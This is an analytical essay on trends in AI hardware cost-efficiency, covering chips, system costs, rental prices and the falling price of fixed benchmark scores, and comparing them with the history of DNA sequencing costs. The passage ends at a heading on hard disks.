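Breakdowns and idle spare machines waste some of the computing time that a cluster's owner pays for. In a worked example by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, the waste is between 13.5 and 28 percent. Cutting it from 28 to 13.5 percent would be a one-time gain of 21 percent in useful work per dollar.

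### How slow parts hold back the whole

Suppose that AI chips are half of a system's cost and that computing per dollar of chip grows 80 percent a year. The other half, which covers networking, buildings, power and cooling, gets 20 percent cheaper each year per unit of computing. After t years, the cost of a fixed amount of computing, starting from 1, is

cost = 0.5 / 1.8^t + 0.5 × 0.8^t

| Year | Chips | Everything else | Total cost | Computing per dollar | Gain in the year |
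|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 1.0 | |
| 1 | 27.8 | 40.0 | 67.8 | 1.5 | 48% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 32.0 | 47.4 | 2.1 | 43% |
| 3 | 8.6 | 25.6 | 34.2 | 2.9 | 39% |
| 4 | 4.8 | 20.5 | 25.2 | 4.0 | 35% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 16.4 | 19.0 | 5.3 | 33% |

The chips become 19 times as cost-effective in five years, but the whole system improves only 5.3-fold, or 39 percent a year, doubling every 2.1 years. After ten years, the chips have improved 357-fold and the system 18-fold. The system's yearly gain keeps shrinking because the chips become a smaller part of the total cost, falling to 14 percent after five years and 2.5 percent after ten. The gain eventually falls towards 25 percent a year, the rate at which the slower half of the system improves. To sustain 80 percent a year for the whole system, the other costs would also have to fall by 44 percent a year.

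A 20 percent yearly fall in the other costs is a reasonable guess. The cost of buildings, transformers and cooling depends on how many watts they must handle, so their cost per unit of computing falls as chips become more energy-efficient. If building costs per megawatt stay constant and efficiency rises 34 percent a year, as it does for whole AI supercomputers, the building cost per unit of computing falls 25 percent a year.

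According to SemiAnalysis, a server with eight H100s costs about $190,000, or $250,000 with networking, storage and other items. A GB200 NVL72, a cabinet that links 72 Blackwell GPUs, costs $3.1 million, or $3.9 million with the extras. The extras come to $7,500 for each H100 and $11,100 for each Blackwell GPU. If a Blackwell GPU does 2.2 times the work, as the B200's 16-bit speed suggests, the extras cost a third less per unit of computing, which over two years is a fall of 18 percent a year. The true fall is probably slower, because the cabinet's price already includes the links between its GPUs, while H100 owners buy some of the comparable links as extras.

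### The record of AI supercomputers

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and co-authors collected data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest at launch.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, 16-bit | 150% | 9 months |
| Number of chips | 60% | 1.5 years |
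| Performance per chip | 60% | 1.5 years |
| Hardware cost, adjusted for inflation | 90% | 1.1 years |
| Power | 100% | 1 year |
| Performance per watt | 34% | 2.4 years |
| Performance per dollar of hardware | 32% | 2.5 years |

The last row is 2.5 divided by 1.9. It is approximate, since the same division for power gives a gain of 25 percent a year in performance per watt, while a direct fit gives 34 percent. The cost estimate for a single machine may also be wrong by a factor of up to three. But even the most favourable ends of the two 90 percent intervals, 2.7 for performance and 1.8 for cost, give a cost-efficiency gain of only 50 percent a year. Companies got most of their extra computing by buying more chips and more expensive ones.

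Almost all of the gain in energy efficiency came from the chips. The researchers assumed that losses in cooling and power conversion followed industry-wide trends, which improved efficiency by less than 5 percent a year and had little room to continue. A site with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.14 would become only 14 percent more efficient if it eliminated those losses.

Comparing single machines can give a very different answer. Colossus, which the AI company xAI had expanded to 200,000 chips by March 2025, had over 50 times the performance of Summit, the American government machine that led in 2019. It cost about $7 billion, compared with $200 million for Summit in 2025 dollars, so its performance per dollar was only about one and a half times Summit's, six years later. Summit's low price probably explains much of this, because public projects often get larger discounts on hardware.

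The researchers also extended their trends to June 2030, when the leading machine would have 100 times the performance of Colossus and cost $200 billion. Each dollar would then buy about 3.5 times as much performance. If performance per dollar grew 80 percent a year instead, the same machine would cost about $32 billion.

Growth in size has sped up since their data ended. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 230 percent a year. Without costs for the same sites, that figure does not show whether a dollar buys more capacity.

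### Gains from designing the parts together

A system can also improve faster than its chips. A large AI model does not fit on one GPU, so it runs on many, which must exchange results for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model writes. Suppose a GPU spends 20 percent of its time on arithmetic and 80 percent waiting for memory and other GPUs. Doubling its arithmetic speed would make the system only 11 percent faster, but also doubling the speed of the memory and the links between GPUs would make it twice as fast.

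Nvidia designed its Rubin generation on this principle. Its main product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, links 72 GPUs in a cabinet, as the Blackwell versions do. Nvidia says it designed seven chips together for computing, networking and storage. The design also includes cooling. According to Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, cooling Rubin entirely with liquid lowers the PUE from about 1.25 to 1.1, which leaves a site 14 percent more power for computing.

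Nvidia claims that Rubin produces tokens at about a tenth of Blackwell's cost when running Kimi K2, a large Chinese model. For training, it claims a gain of up to four times, before counting the system's higher price. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, written for SemiAnalysis, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) estimate that owning one Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour, against $1.84 for a GB200 and $2.36 for the newer GB300. If Nvidia's training claim refers to work per GPU, Rubin does up to 2.1 or 2.6 times as much training per dollar, depending on whether the baseline is the GB200 or the GB300.

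Ibarra and colleagues also combined their cost estimates with tests that the cloud company CoreWeave ran on an early Rubin system, using the model DeepSeek R1. SemiAnalysis later ran its own benchmark, AgentX, which imitates AI agents writing software over many steps. Asianet Newsable reports that at one setting Rubin delivered up to 67 times as much output per dollar of total cost as GB300. In the same analysis, Rubin brought in 39 percent more revenue and 42 percent more profit per gigawatt than the strongest GB300 configuration.

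| Rubin compared with | Test | Speed for each user, tokens per second | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | Nvidia, Kimi K2 | not given | about 10 times |
| GB200, 2026 software | DeepSeek R1 | up to 100 | 1.5 times |
| GB200, 2026 software | DeepSeek R1 | 200–250 | 3 times |
| GB200, 2025 software | DeepSeek R1 | 150 | 8 times |
| GB300, 2026 software | DeepSeek R1 | 300 | 5 times |
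| GB300 | SemiAnalysis, AgentX | 170 | up to 67 times |

Part of the spread comes from software. Blackwell systems got much faster during their first year as engineers improved their software, so comparing Rubin with Blackwell running 2025 software overstates Rubin's advantage. Ibarra and colleagues recommend the 2026 figures for anyone buying now, but they expect Rubin to improve as its own software matures.

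### Why the operating point matters so much

Most of the spread comes from the speed at which the system has to answer each user. An AI system usually serves many users at once, one token each per step. Suppose a step takes a fixed time a, mostly for reading the model from memory and passing data between GPUs, plus a time c for each user. With b users, the step takes a + b × c seconds. If every user must receive s tokens a second, a step can take only 1/s seconds, so the system can serve

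b = (1/s − a) / c

users at once, and it produces b × s = (1 − a × s) / c tokens a second in total. Output falls in a straight line as s rises and reaches zero at s = 1/a.

In an example with invented times, an old system has a = 5 milliseconds and c = 0.1 milliseconds. A new one halves both times but costs 1.5 times as much per hour, roughly the ratio between Rubin and GB300.

| Speed for each user, tokens per second | Old system, total output | New system, total output | Gain | Gain per dollar |
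|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9,000 | 19,000 | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 100 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 3 times | 2 times |
| 150 | 2,500 | 12,500 | 5 times | 3.3 times |
| 190 | 500 | 10,500 | 21 times | 14 times |
| 250 | impossible | 7,500 | | |

The new system is exactly twice as fast in every part, but its gain per dollar ranges from 1.4 to 14 times and then becomes infinite. The large ratios occur because the old system is near its top speed and can serve only two or three users at a time.

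Ibarra and colleagues attribute Rubin's largest measured lead over GB300, at 300 tokens a second, to GB300 running at its last, barely viable setting. At 350, neither Blackwell system could run the model. The AgentX figures probably have the same cause. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, an Nvidia blog post (Koparkar, 2026), gives a cost per token up to 35 times lower than GB300's. Nvidia's matching 30-fold gain in output per megawatt is for 160 tokens a second per user, and SemiAnalysis's 67-fold figure is for 170.

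The 67-fold gain applies to users who need 170 tokens a second, but the owner of a GB300 would normally run it at a slower, more profitable setting, so the 39 percent gain in revenue is more useful for estimating an average. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article, puts the capital cost at $37.40 per watt for GB300 and $38.10 for Rubin, so revenue per dollar of capital rises about 36 percent. If Rubin follows GB300 by 18 months, that is 23 percent a year, or a doubling every 3.3 years. Revenue is only a rough measure of useful work, since it depends on what customers pay for faster answers.

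Epoch AI has tried to measure the whole stock of AI hardware, counting memory and communication as well as arithmetic. Its *Our latest work* lists the Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, as a comparison of AI hardware "beyond FLOP/s". Using the index and data on chip sales, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

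Neither figure accounts for spending, so neither is a gain in cost-efficiency. But dividing one by the other implies that each unit of 8-bit computing could do 77 percent more agent work than a year before. If computing per dollar also grew 49 percent, as Epoch AI's trend for AI chips suggests, agent work per dollar would have grown about 160 percent, twice the 80 percent in question.

This kind of gain comes from wasting less of the arithmetic that the chips can already do, so it has a limit. S&P Global (2026) puts GPU utilisation at 30 to 40 percent and the target at 70 to 80 percent. A chip that goes from 35 percent to full use does 2.9 times as much work, and growth of 77 percent a year would reach that limit in less than two years. After that, agent work per dollar can again grow only as fast as arithmetic per dollar.

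### What renting an H100 has cost

Many AI companies rent their chips, so improvements in hardware do not reach everyone who pays for computing. The rental price of the H100, which went on sale in 2022, shows how far the market price can move from the cost of the hardware.

The purchase price of an H100 fell slowly from 2023 to 2025, and the price of renting one for a year reached its lowest point in October 2025. By May 2026 that rental price had risen 40 percent, according to Nishball and colleagues. Spot prices, which customers pay for computing without a contract, reached their lowest point in February 2026 and had risen more than 40 percent by the middle of the year, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

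Prices kept rising into the autumn. Joan Westenberg reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) raised the price of its Capacity Blocks, which let customers reserve GPUs in advance, from $5.19 to $5.97 per H100-hour between August and October 2026. The smaller cloud companies Lambda, Runpod and Nebius also raised their listed prices.

An H100 rented for 40 percent more in May 2026 than in October 2025. If cost-efficiency had improved by 80 percent a year, it would have rented for 29 percent less, so a dollar bought half as much computing as that rate implies. Customers could have moved to newer chips, but those were scarce as well.

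H100 rental prices vary too widely for a single figure to describe them. Patel calculates that an H100 able to do a software engineer's job should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the spot price. This implies a spot price of about $1.90 an hour, and AWS was charging about three times that a few months later. A series that combines spot prices, one-year contracts and reserved blocks can therefore show a rise or fall that no customer experienced.

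### Why prices rose

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

Patel estimates that leading AI companies triple their computing each year, with a factor of 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new chip factories, and 1.8 from shifting advanced manufacturing capacity from phones and other products to AI. Only the improvement in chips, a gain of 40 percent a year, makes computing cheaper to produce. Patel expects the shift in capacity to run out around the end of 2027, when AI's share of 3-nanometre production will have risen from 60 to 86 percent.

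Memory ran short too. Nishball and colleagues report that memory prices rose sixfold in a year and that DRAM factories were running at over 90 percent of capacity. They estimate that Nvidia paid about $8 per gigabyte in early 2026 for the memory modules that go with Rubin's processors, and think the price could pass $13 by the end of the year.

How much of a rise in memory prices reaches the buyer depends on the seller's markup. Memory makes up almost half of a B200's production cost, so a doubling of its price would raise that cost by 45 percent. Nvidia could absorb the increase, raise a $35,000 price by 8 percent to cover only the extra cost, or raise it by 45 percent to keep its percentage margin constant.

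### Resource cost and price

The resource cost of computing is the silicon, labour, machinery, electricity and other resources used up to provide it. The price is what a buyer pays, which also includes suppliers' profits. When Nvidia or a cloud company raises its margin, the price rises but the resource cost stays the same.

Nishball and colleagues calculate that a cloud company would need to charge $4.92 per GPU-hour for Rubin to earn the 15.6 percent yearly return it gets on a GB300. Customers would have no reason to pay more than $12.25, because above that price a GB300 would do the same arithmetic for less. Both figures are based on the price of renting a GB300 for five years, about 70 cents an hour for each 10^15 8-bit operations per second. The last column again assumes an 18-month gap between the two systems.

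| Rubin's rental price per GPU-hour | Computing per dollar, GB300 = 1 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| $4.92 | 2.5 | 84% (doubling every 1.1 years) |
| $8.00 | 1.5 | 33% (doubling every 2.4 years) |
| $12.25 | 1 | none |

The hardware and the cost of making it are the same in all three rows. At the lowest price, the customer gets the whole improvement, which slightly exceeds 80 percent a year for one generation. At $8.00, the cloud company would earn 38 percent a year and the customer would get much less of the improvement. Nishball and colleagues think that Nvidia could raise its server prices by about 40 percent and still leave cloud companies room to charge more.

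The resource cost matters more for a twenty-year forecast, because high profits attract competitors and new factories. An AI company's budget for next year depends on the price it faces, which is the cost of ownership if it owns its data centres and the market rate if it rents them.

The highest rents of 2026 were several times the cost of ownership. Patel cites reports that Google was paying SpaceX, which also rents out AI data centres, $900 million a month for 110,000 GB200 and GB300 GPUs. That is about $11 per GPU-hour, or five times what Ibarra and colleagues estimate such a GPU costs its owner. If the shortage ended and rents like these fell to the owner's cost, the renter would get five times as much computing per dollar without any improvement in the hardware. That equals almost three years of growth at 80 percent a year, but extrapolating it would mistake the end of a shortage for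 technical progress.

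## The cost of a fixed level of AI performance

Most AI customers buy answers rather than GPU-hours, and the number of answers of a given quality that a dollar buys has grown much faster than 80 percent a year. Epoch AI estimates, in the report by Roodman and Luke Emberson, that the price of such an answer falls 13-fold every year. A dollar therefore buys 1,200 percent more each year, and the amount it buys doubles about every three months. Cheaper computing accounts for only a small part of this gain.

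### The cheapest way to reach a score

Emberson and Roodman used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For a given score on each benchmark, they found the cheapest way to reach it at different dates over three years. They calculated the cost of a question by multiplying the number of tokens a model uses on it by the price per token. They compared different models and different settings of the same model, since many models can reason for a longer or shorter time.

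The price of reaching a given benchmark score can fall without cheaper chips. In an invented example, a model released in January answers 60 percent of a benchmark's questions correctly at 10 cents a question. In June, a new model scores 70 percent at 4 cents, so the price of a 60 percent score also falls to 4 cents. In October, engineers discover that the June model still scores 62 percent when it reasons more briefly, at 1 cent a question. The price has fallen tenfold in nine months.

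Roodman and Bye give separate rates for different kinds of test and for scores of different ages. The last two columns convert these rates into growth in what a dollar buys.

| Prices measured | Fall per quarter | Fall per year | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold | 1,200% | 3.2 months |
| Games | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold | 600–900% | 3.7–4.2 months |
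| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold | 1,500–1,800% | 2.8–3.0 months |
| Scores that a model has just reached | 66% | 75-fold | 7,400% | 1.9 months |
| The same scores two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold | 370% | 5.4 months |

Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while it is the only one offering a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. The 47 percent average therefore depends on the mix of scores in the sample, and would be lower if the sample contained only scores that models had reached long ago.

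Epoch AI's chart of AI prices goes back five years, but Tom's Hardware notes that the measurements start in 2023 and that Epoch AI extrapolated the earlier prices.

Roodman and Bye's main example uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at doctoral level. They set the threshold at 75 percent after adjusting for guessing. With four options per question, this equals a raw score of 81.25 percent, the figure Tom's Hardware reports. In January 2025, reaching this score cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3. Just under 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, a 725-fold fall.

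Another Epoch AI table dates the release of o3 to April 2025, so the January date in this comparison fits the smaller o3-mini better. Epoch AI's final price probably includes OpenAI's 80 percent cut in Luna's price, which came on 30 July 2026, according to Willison (2026). Without that cut, the price would have fallen about 145-fold.

Over those 18 months, AI chips improving at 49 percent a year would have raised computing per dollar 1.8-fold. Everything else would have had to contribute a factor of about 400. Even at 80 percent a year, chips would have contributed a factor of only 2.4.

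### Separating algorithms from chips

In 2020, OpenAI's Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that training a network to recognise images as well as a well-known 2012 system took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012. The computing required halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68 percent a year. Because they counted operations, this figure measures software progress and excludes savings from cheaper chips.

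Prices include every kind of saving, and separating them takes more steps. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and combined them with the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks. They then fitted the equation

log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × t

where t is time in years and c gives the yearly change in price at a constant score. The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 100 percent. A rise from 90 to 95 percent counts almost four times as much as a rise from 50 to 55.

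Their main results use only models on the price frontier, which excludes any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. The price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a set of mathematics problems in the style of AIME, an American school competition. The estimate was 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, but with 13 data points the 90 percent interval includes no fall.

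To isolate the technical part of the price decline, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download these models and many companies can sell access to the same one, so its price should stay close to the cost of the GPUs that run it. On the frontier, open models became 4.6 times cheaper a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 times cheaper on the mathematics problems. The researchers divided these figures by the gain from cheaper hardware and attributed the rest to algorithms. They thought prices fell faster among all models because profit margins were shrinking.

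| Source of the yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Better algorithms | 3.22 | 3.28 |
| Lower margins | 1.15 | 2.49 |
| All three multiplied | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Hardware's share of the fall | 21% | 15% |

Because the factors multiply, the last row compares their logarithms: ln 1.43 is 21 percent of ln 5.3.

The hardware factor is probably a little too high. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that hardware costs fall 30 percent a year, which gives 43 percent more computing per dollar. But the Epoch AI page they cite is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, and a 30 percent gain in performance per dollar lowers cost by only 23 percent. With a 23 percent decline, hardware's share is 16 percent on GPQA Diamond and 11 percent on mathematics.

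The result is similar for Epoch AI's faster rate, a 13-fold fall in price each year. Chips improving 49 percent a year account for 16 percent of that fall, and the other sources together lower prices almost ninefold a year. If those other sources stayed the same, the price would fall 12-fold a year with chips improving 40 percent a year, and 16-fold with chips improving 80 percent. Both figures lie within the range that Roodman and Bye found across benchmarks, so we cannot tell from the price of AI performance which hardware rate is right. A forecast that already has a separate term for better algorithms would count their effect twice if it treated the whole 13-fold fall as cheaper computing.

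The estimate for algorithms is uncertain, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond. Among all open models, including those off the price frontier, prices on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year. That is less than the hardware gain alone, which leaves no gain to credit to algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues reply that many developers design their models for speed or for other skills. They also compare their result with a study that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency with hardware held constant. But that gain covers 2023 to 2025, and if it took two years, it was only about 76 percent a year.

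Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten between sources. In Tadepalli's model of AI systems that speed up AI research, this rate is the largest source of uncertainty about whether progress would feed on itself.

The gains also seem smaller for easier tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. At the lower rate, a dollar buys 70 percent more each year and twice as much every 1.3 years, which is not much faster than the chips improved. Once developers have found the main software savings for an ability, its price may fall only slightly faster than hardware improves.

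### Smaller models, shorter answers and fuller GPUs

Gundlach and colleagues' term for algorithms includes several savings. One is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate the answers and reasoning of a large one. The small model does less arithmetic for each token, so it costs less to run. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), an economic study of language models, attributes most gains in cost-efficiency to new kinds of model. It finds that small models mattered most for basic arithmetic tasks, large ones for tasks that need knowledge, and reasoning models for complex mathematics.

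Models can also reach the same score with fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share. The total cost fell only threefold, so each token must have cost almost three times as much, and an index of token prices would have risen.

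Better serving software lets the same GPUs produce more tokens. Willison reports that OpenAI credited the July 2026 price cuts partly to its GPT-5.6 Sol model, which had improved how requests were spread across machines and found calculations that could be done in advance or skipped. According to Latent Space's *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%*, the cost of GPT-5.4's level of performance fell 13-fold in four months. Better serving is the one software saving that also raises compute cost-efficiency, but the gains end when the GPUs are fully used.

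Distillation has limits too. Epoch AI expects that models below some size won't be able to do general work, however well developers train them.

Like Nvidia, AI companies can cut their margins only so far. If a company with a gross margin of 80 percent lowered its prices 2.5-fold a year, the rate in the mathematics column, through margin cuts alone, it would be selling at cost in less than two years. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks.

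### Why bills rise while old abilities get cheaper

The price of a fixed benchmark score falls, but customers and AI companies keep moving to higher scores. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. They explain that if prices fall tenfold but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much computing, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

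*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on testing AI, explains that reasoning models make this trade possible because they usually do better when they reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond among frontier-priced models came with higher spending per question. At the extreme, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

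Recent flagship models follow the same pattern. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on one index, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5. Total token use rose more than 25-fold in a year.

A hypothetical company pays $1,000 a month for AI to answer its letters, and a year later the same work costs $77. By then a new model can write the company's software, which no earlier model could do, and the company pays $2,000 a month for that. Its total bill has roughly doubled, even though the price of answering its letters has fallen by a factor of 13.

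AI developers also face rising computing costs. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites Epoch AI research estimating that the cost of training frontier language models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. Lower prices for existing capabilities do little to reduce the computing that newer models need.

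### Benchmarks, starting points and subsidies

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests or accidentally train it on the test questions. New small models may then look better on benchmarks than they are in use, which would exaggerate the fall in price. Epoch AI acknowledges that distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price of a token at constant capability fell about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The estimate uses 21,024 list prices and a capability scale based on many benchmarks. At that rate, a dollar bought 67 percent more each year, doubling every 1.4 years. This gain is below the 80 percent in question, but its 95 percent interval runs from 12 to 144 percent. All of the fall in price came in 2025, with none from January to July 2026.

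Six of the benchmarks that anchor Zhu's scale showed signs of leaked questions. Removing them hardly changed the ranking of models, but by one method it lowered the estimated yearly gain from 112 to 42 percent. Such an index depends on how much better one model is than another, and leaked questions distort the size of that gap even when they don't change the ranking.

Zhu's index does not refute Epoch AI's result, because it tracks typical list prices instead of the cheapest option and misses the savings when a model needs fewer tokens. Zhu also tried to measure the price per task, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test the 13-fold figure. Nobody has shown that leaked questions inflated Epoch AI's rate in the same proportion as Zhu's, but if they did, prices would still have fallen about 3.3-fold a year.

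The choice of starting point can also inflate a rate, as data from an earlier Epoch AI study show. The study found that token prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, eight points better than guessing, at $37.50 per million tokens. That price was for OpenAI's most capable general model, which was not designed to reach that score cheaply.

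| Cheapest model to match GPT-4's score | Date | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 |

The price of a fixed level of AI performance fell about 27-fold a year from GPT-4 to Phi 4. Starting from Claude 3 Haiku, it fell about sixfold a year, and over the last seven months it barely changed.

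Buyers in 2023 had to pay GPT-4's price, so the early fall saved them money. But it is a poor basis for a forecast, because the first cheaper model removes most of the excess in the price at once. The rate for two-year-old scores avoids much of this problem. Dividing that 4.7-fold yearly fall by the 1.49-fold gain in chips leaves about 3.1-fold, close to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for algorithms.

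Prices can also fall because companies sell at a loss. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, argued that investors' money subsidises AI users and that the curve would be much flatter if it included the companies' losses. Subsidies may well explain some price cuts, but they cannot explain the trend. If they alone caused a 13-fold yearly fall, companies would be selling answers for 1/169 of what they cost after two years. The frontier price of open models, whose hosts have less reason to sell at a loss, also fell more than fourfold a year.

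Another commenter on the article, who posts as Mira, pointed out that a finished job costs more than the AI's answer, because someone has to retry failures and check the result. Suppose an answer costs 10 cents and a person's check of it costs 50. If the price of the answer then falls 13-fold, the finished job costs 51 cents instead of 60, so a dollar buys only 18 percent more finished work.

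## DNA sequencing and hard disks: how two other fast trends went

Outside computing, the best precedent for a gain of 80 percent a year is the cost of reading DNA. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) began collecting cost reports from the sequencing centres it funds in 2001. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand print the full series in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*. Sequencing a human-sized genome cost $95.3 million in September 2001 and $525 in May 2022, so a dollar bought about 181,000 times as much sequencing. That is an average gain of 80 percent a year over almost 21 years, or a doubling every 1.18 years.

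These figures are not adjusted for inflation, which averaged about 2.4 percent a year over the period. In constant dollars, the gain was about 84 percent a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news article, reports the same factor of 1.84 a year from Epoch AI's comparison of technologies. Epoch AI's figure runs to 2025, so it must use other data for the last three years.

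### Four years that made the average

Sequencing costs rarely fell at anything like the average rate.

| Period | Cost per genome | Growth per year in sequencing per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 53% | 1.6 years |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 451% | 5 months |
| October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,743 to $4,211 | 19% | 4.0 years |
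| April to July 2015 | $4,211 to $1,363 | one threefold step | |
| July 2015 to May 2022 | $1,363 to $525 | 15% | 5.0 years |
| Whole record | $95.3 million to $525 | 80% | 1.18 years |

Until 2007 the centres used a method named after the British biochemist Frederick Sanger. It copies a stretch of DNA into fragments of every possible length and sorts them in a hair-thin tube, reading 500 to 600 bases (the letters of DNA) at a time. The centres cut costs by working at larger scale, preparing samples better and using less of the expensive chemicals. While the centres used this method, sequencing per dollar grew 81 percent a year until April 2004 and 35 percent a year after that.

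The second-generation machines that replaced the Sanger method fix huge numbers of short DNA fragments to a surface and read them all at once. NHGRI's cost series switches to these machines in January 2008. By October 2008 a genome cost $342,502, a 21-fold fall in one year. In the blog post *NY Times.com article yesterday on the deluge of data from DNA sequencing*, Koomey highlighted a newspaper's comparison in which sequencing became more than 800 times cheaper over the four years to July 2011, while computing became perhaps four times cheaper.

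The centres' output confirms that the fall in sequencing costs was real. Wetterstrand and LoTempio report in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the centres produced about 2,600 times as much raw DNA sequence in the year to October 2011 as in the year to October 2007, while their annual funding fell from about $124 million to $110 million.

Progress then nearly stopped, with a genome costing $5,901 in April 2012 and $5,731 in October 2014. The threefold drop in 2015 came with Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, a system that kept much the same chemistry but ran many instruments in parallel. Costs stalled again until late 2018, then improved by about 32 percent a year until the series ended.

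The four years from October 2007 cover a fifth of the record but account for 56 percent of the fall in DNA sequencing costs on a logarithmic scale. In the other years, the amount of DNA sequenced per dollar grew 37 percent a year, doubling every 2.2 years. That is close to the 40 percent annual gain for AI chips in 16-bit arithmetic.

Extending the recent trend in the cost of sequencing a genome would have given a forecast that was far too high in 2007 and far too low in 2011. In October 2007, the trend over the previous six years implied a cost of $1.3 million four years later, which was 168 times the actual cost. In October 2011, the trend over the previous four years implied a cost of about $8 by October 2015, when the actual cost was $1,245.

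Prices since 2022 are harder to compare. *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (synthesis.cc, 2025) describes the UG 100, a machine that can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year. *Sequencing Costs* (2025), a personal price guide, assumes $3 per billion bases, or $270 for a genome at NHGRI's usual standard. Compared with $525 in 2022, that would be a gain of 23 percent a year. But the guide lists sample preparation separately, so the gain on NHGRI's definition was probably smaller.

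### What the series counts

NHGRI's cost per genome is a calculated figure, not the bill for an actual genome. The centres reported what they spent on each megabase (a million bases) of raw sequence, and NHGRI multiplied:

cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 megabases × coverage

Coverage is the average number of times the machines read each part of the genome. Repeated reading corrects errors and provides the overlaps needed to put the pieces in order. NHGRI assumed 6-fold coverage for the Sanger method and 30-fold for most second-generation machines, whose reads were only 75 to 150 bases long. The cost of a raw base therefore had to fall to a fifth before a genome became any cheaper. Over the whole record, the gain was 94 percent a year per raw base and 80 percent per genome.

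Cheaper sequencing, like cheaper chip arithmetic in shorter number formats, was not quite the same product as before. From 2008, the costs in the series are based on aligning short reads to an existing reference genome. Assembling a genome without a reference needs more coverage. Wetterstrand and LoTempio point out that the "$1,000 genome" is really a $1,000 alignment, and that machines with longer reads, which make it easier to assemble a genome from scratch, still cost more to use.

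NHGRI's sequencing cost series includes labour, chemicals, utilities, overheads, production software and the sequencing machines, written off over three years. This makes it closer to a measure of total cost than a chip's price-performance is. It excludes developing new technology, quality control, project management, computing equipment and all analysis after the initial data processing, including assembly, finding variants and interpreting results.

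Leaving out the cost of analysis hardly mattered when a genome cost millions, but it matters now. If analysing a genome had cost $500 throughout (an invented figure), including that cost would lower the gain over the whole record only from 80 to 74 percent a year, but would lower the gain after July 2015 from 15 to 9 percent.

Actual projects could also cost more than the calculated figure. The dog genome, published in 2005 and similar in size to the human one, cost about $30 million, while the series gives $13.8 million for October 2005. The series figure is lower because it uses only that quarter's prices, and some of the dog genome was sequenced earlier, at higher prices.

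### Hard disks: a trend that broke

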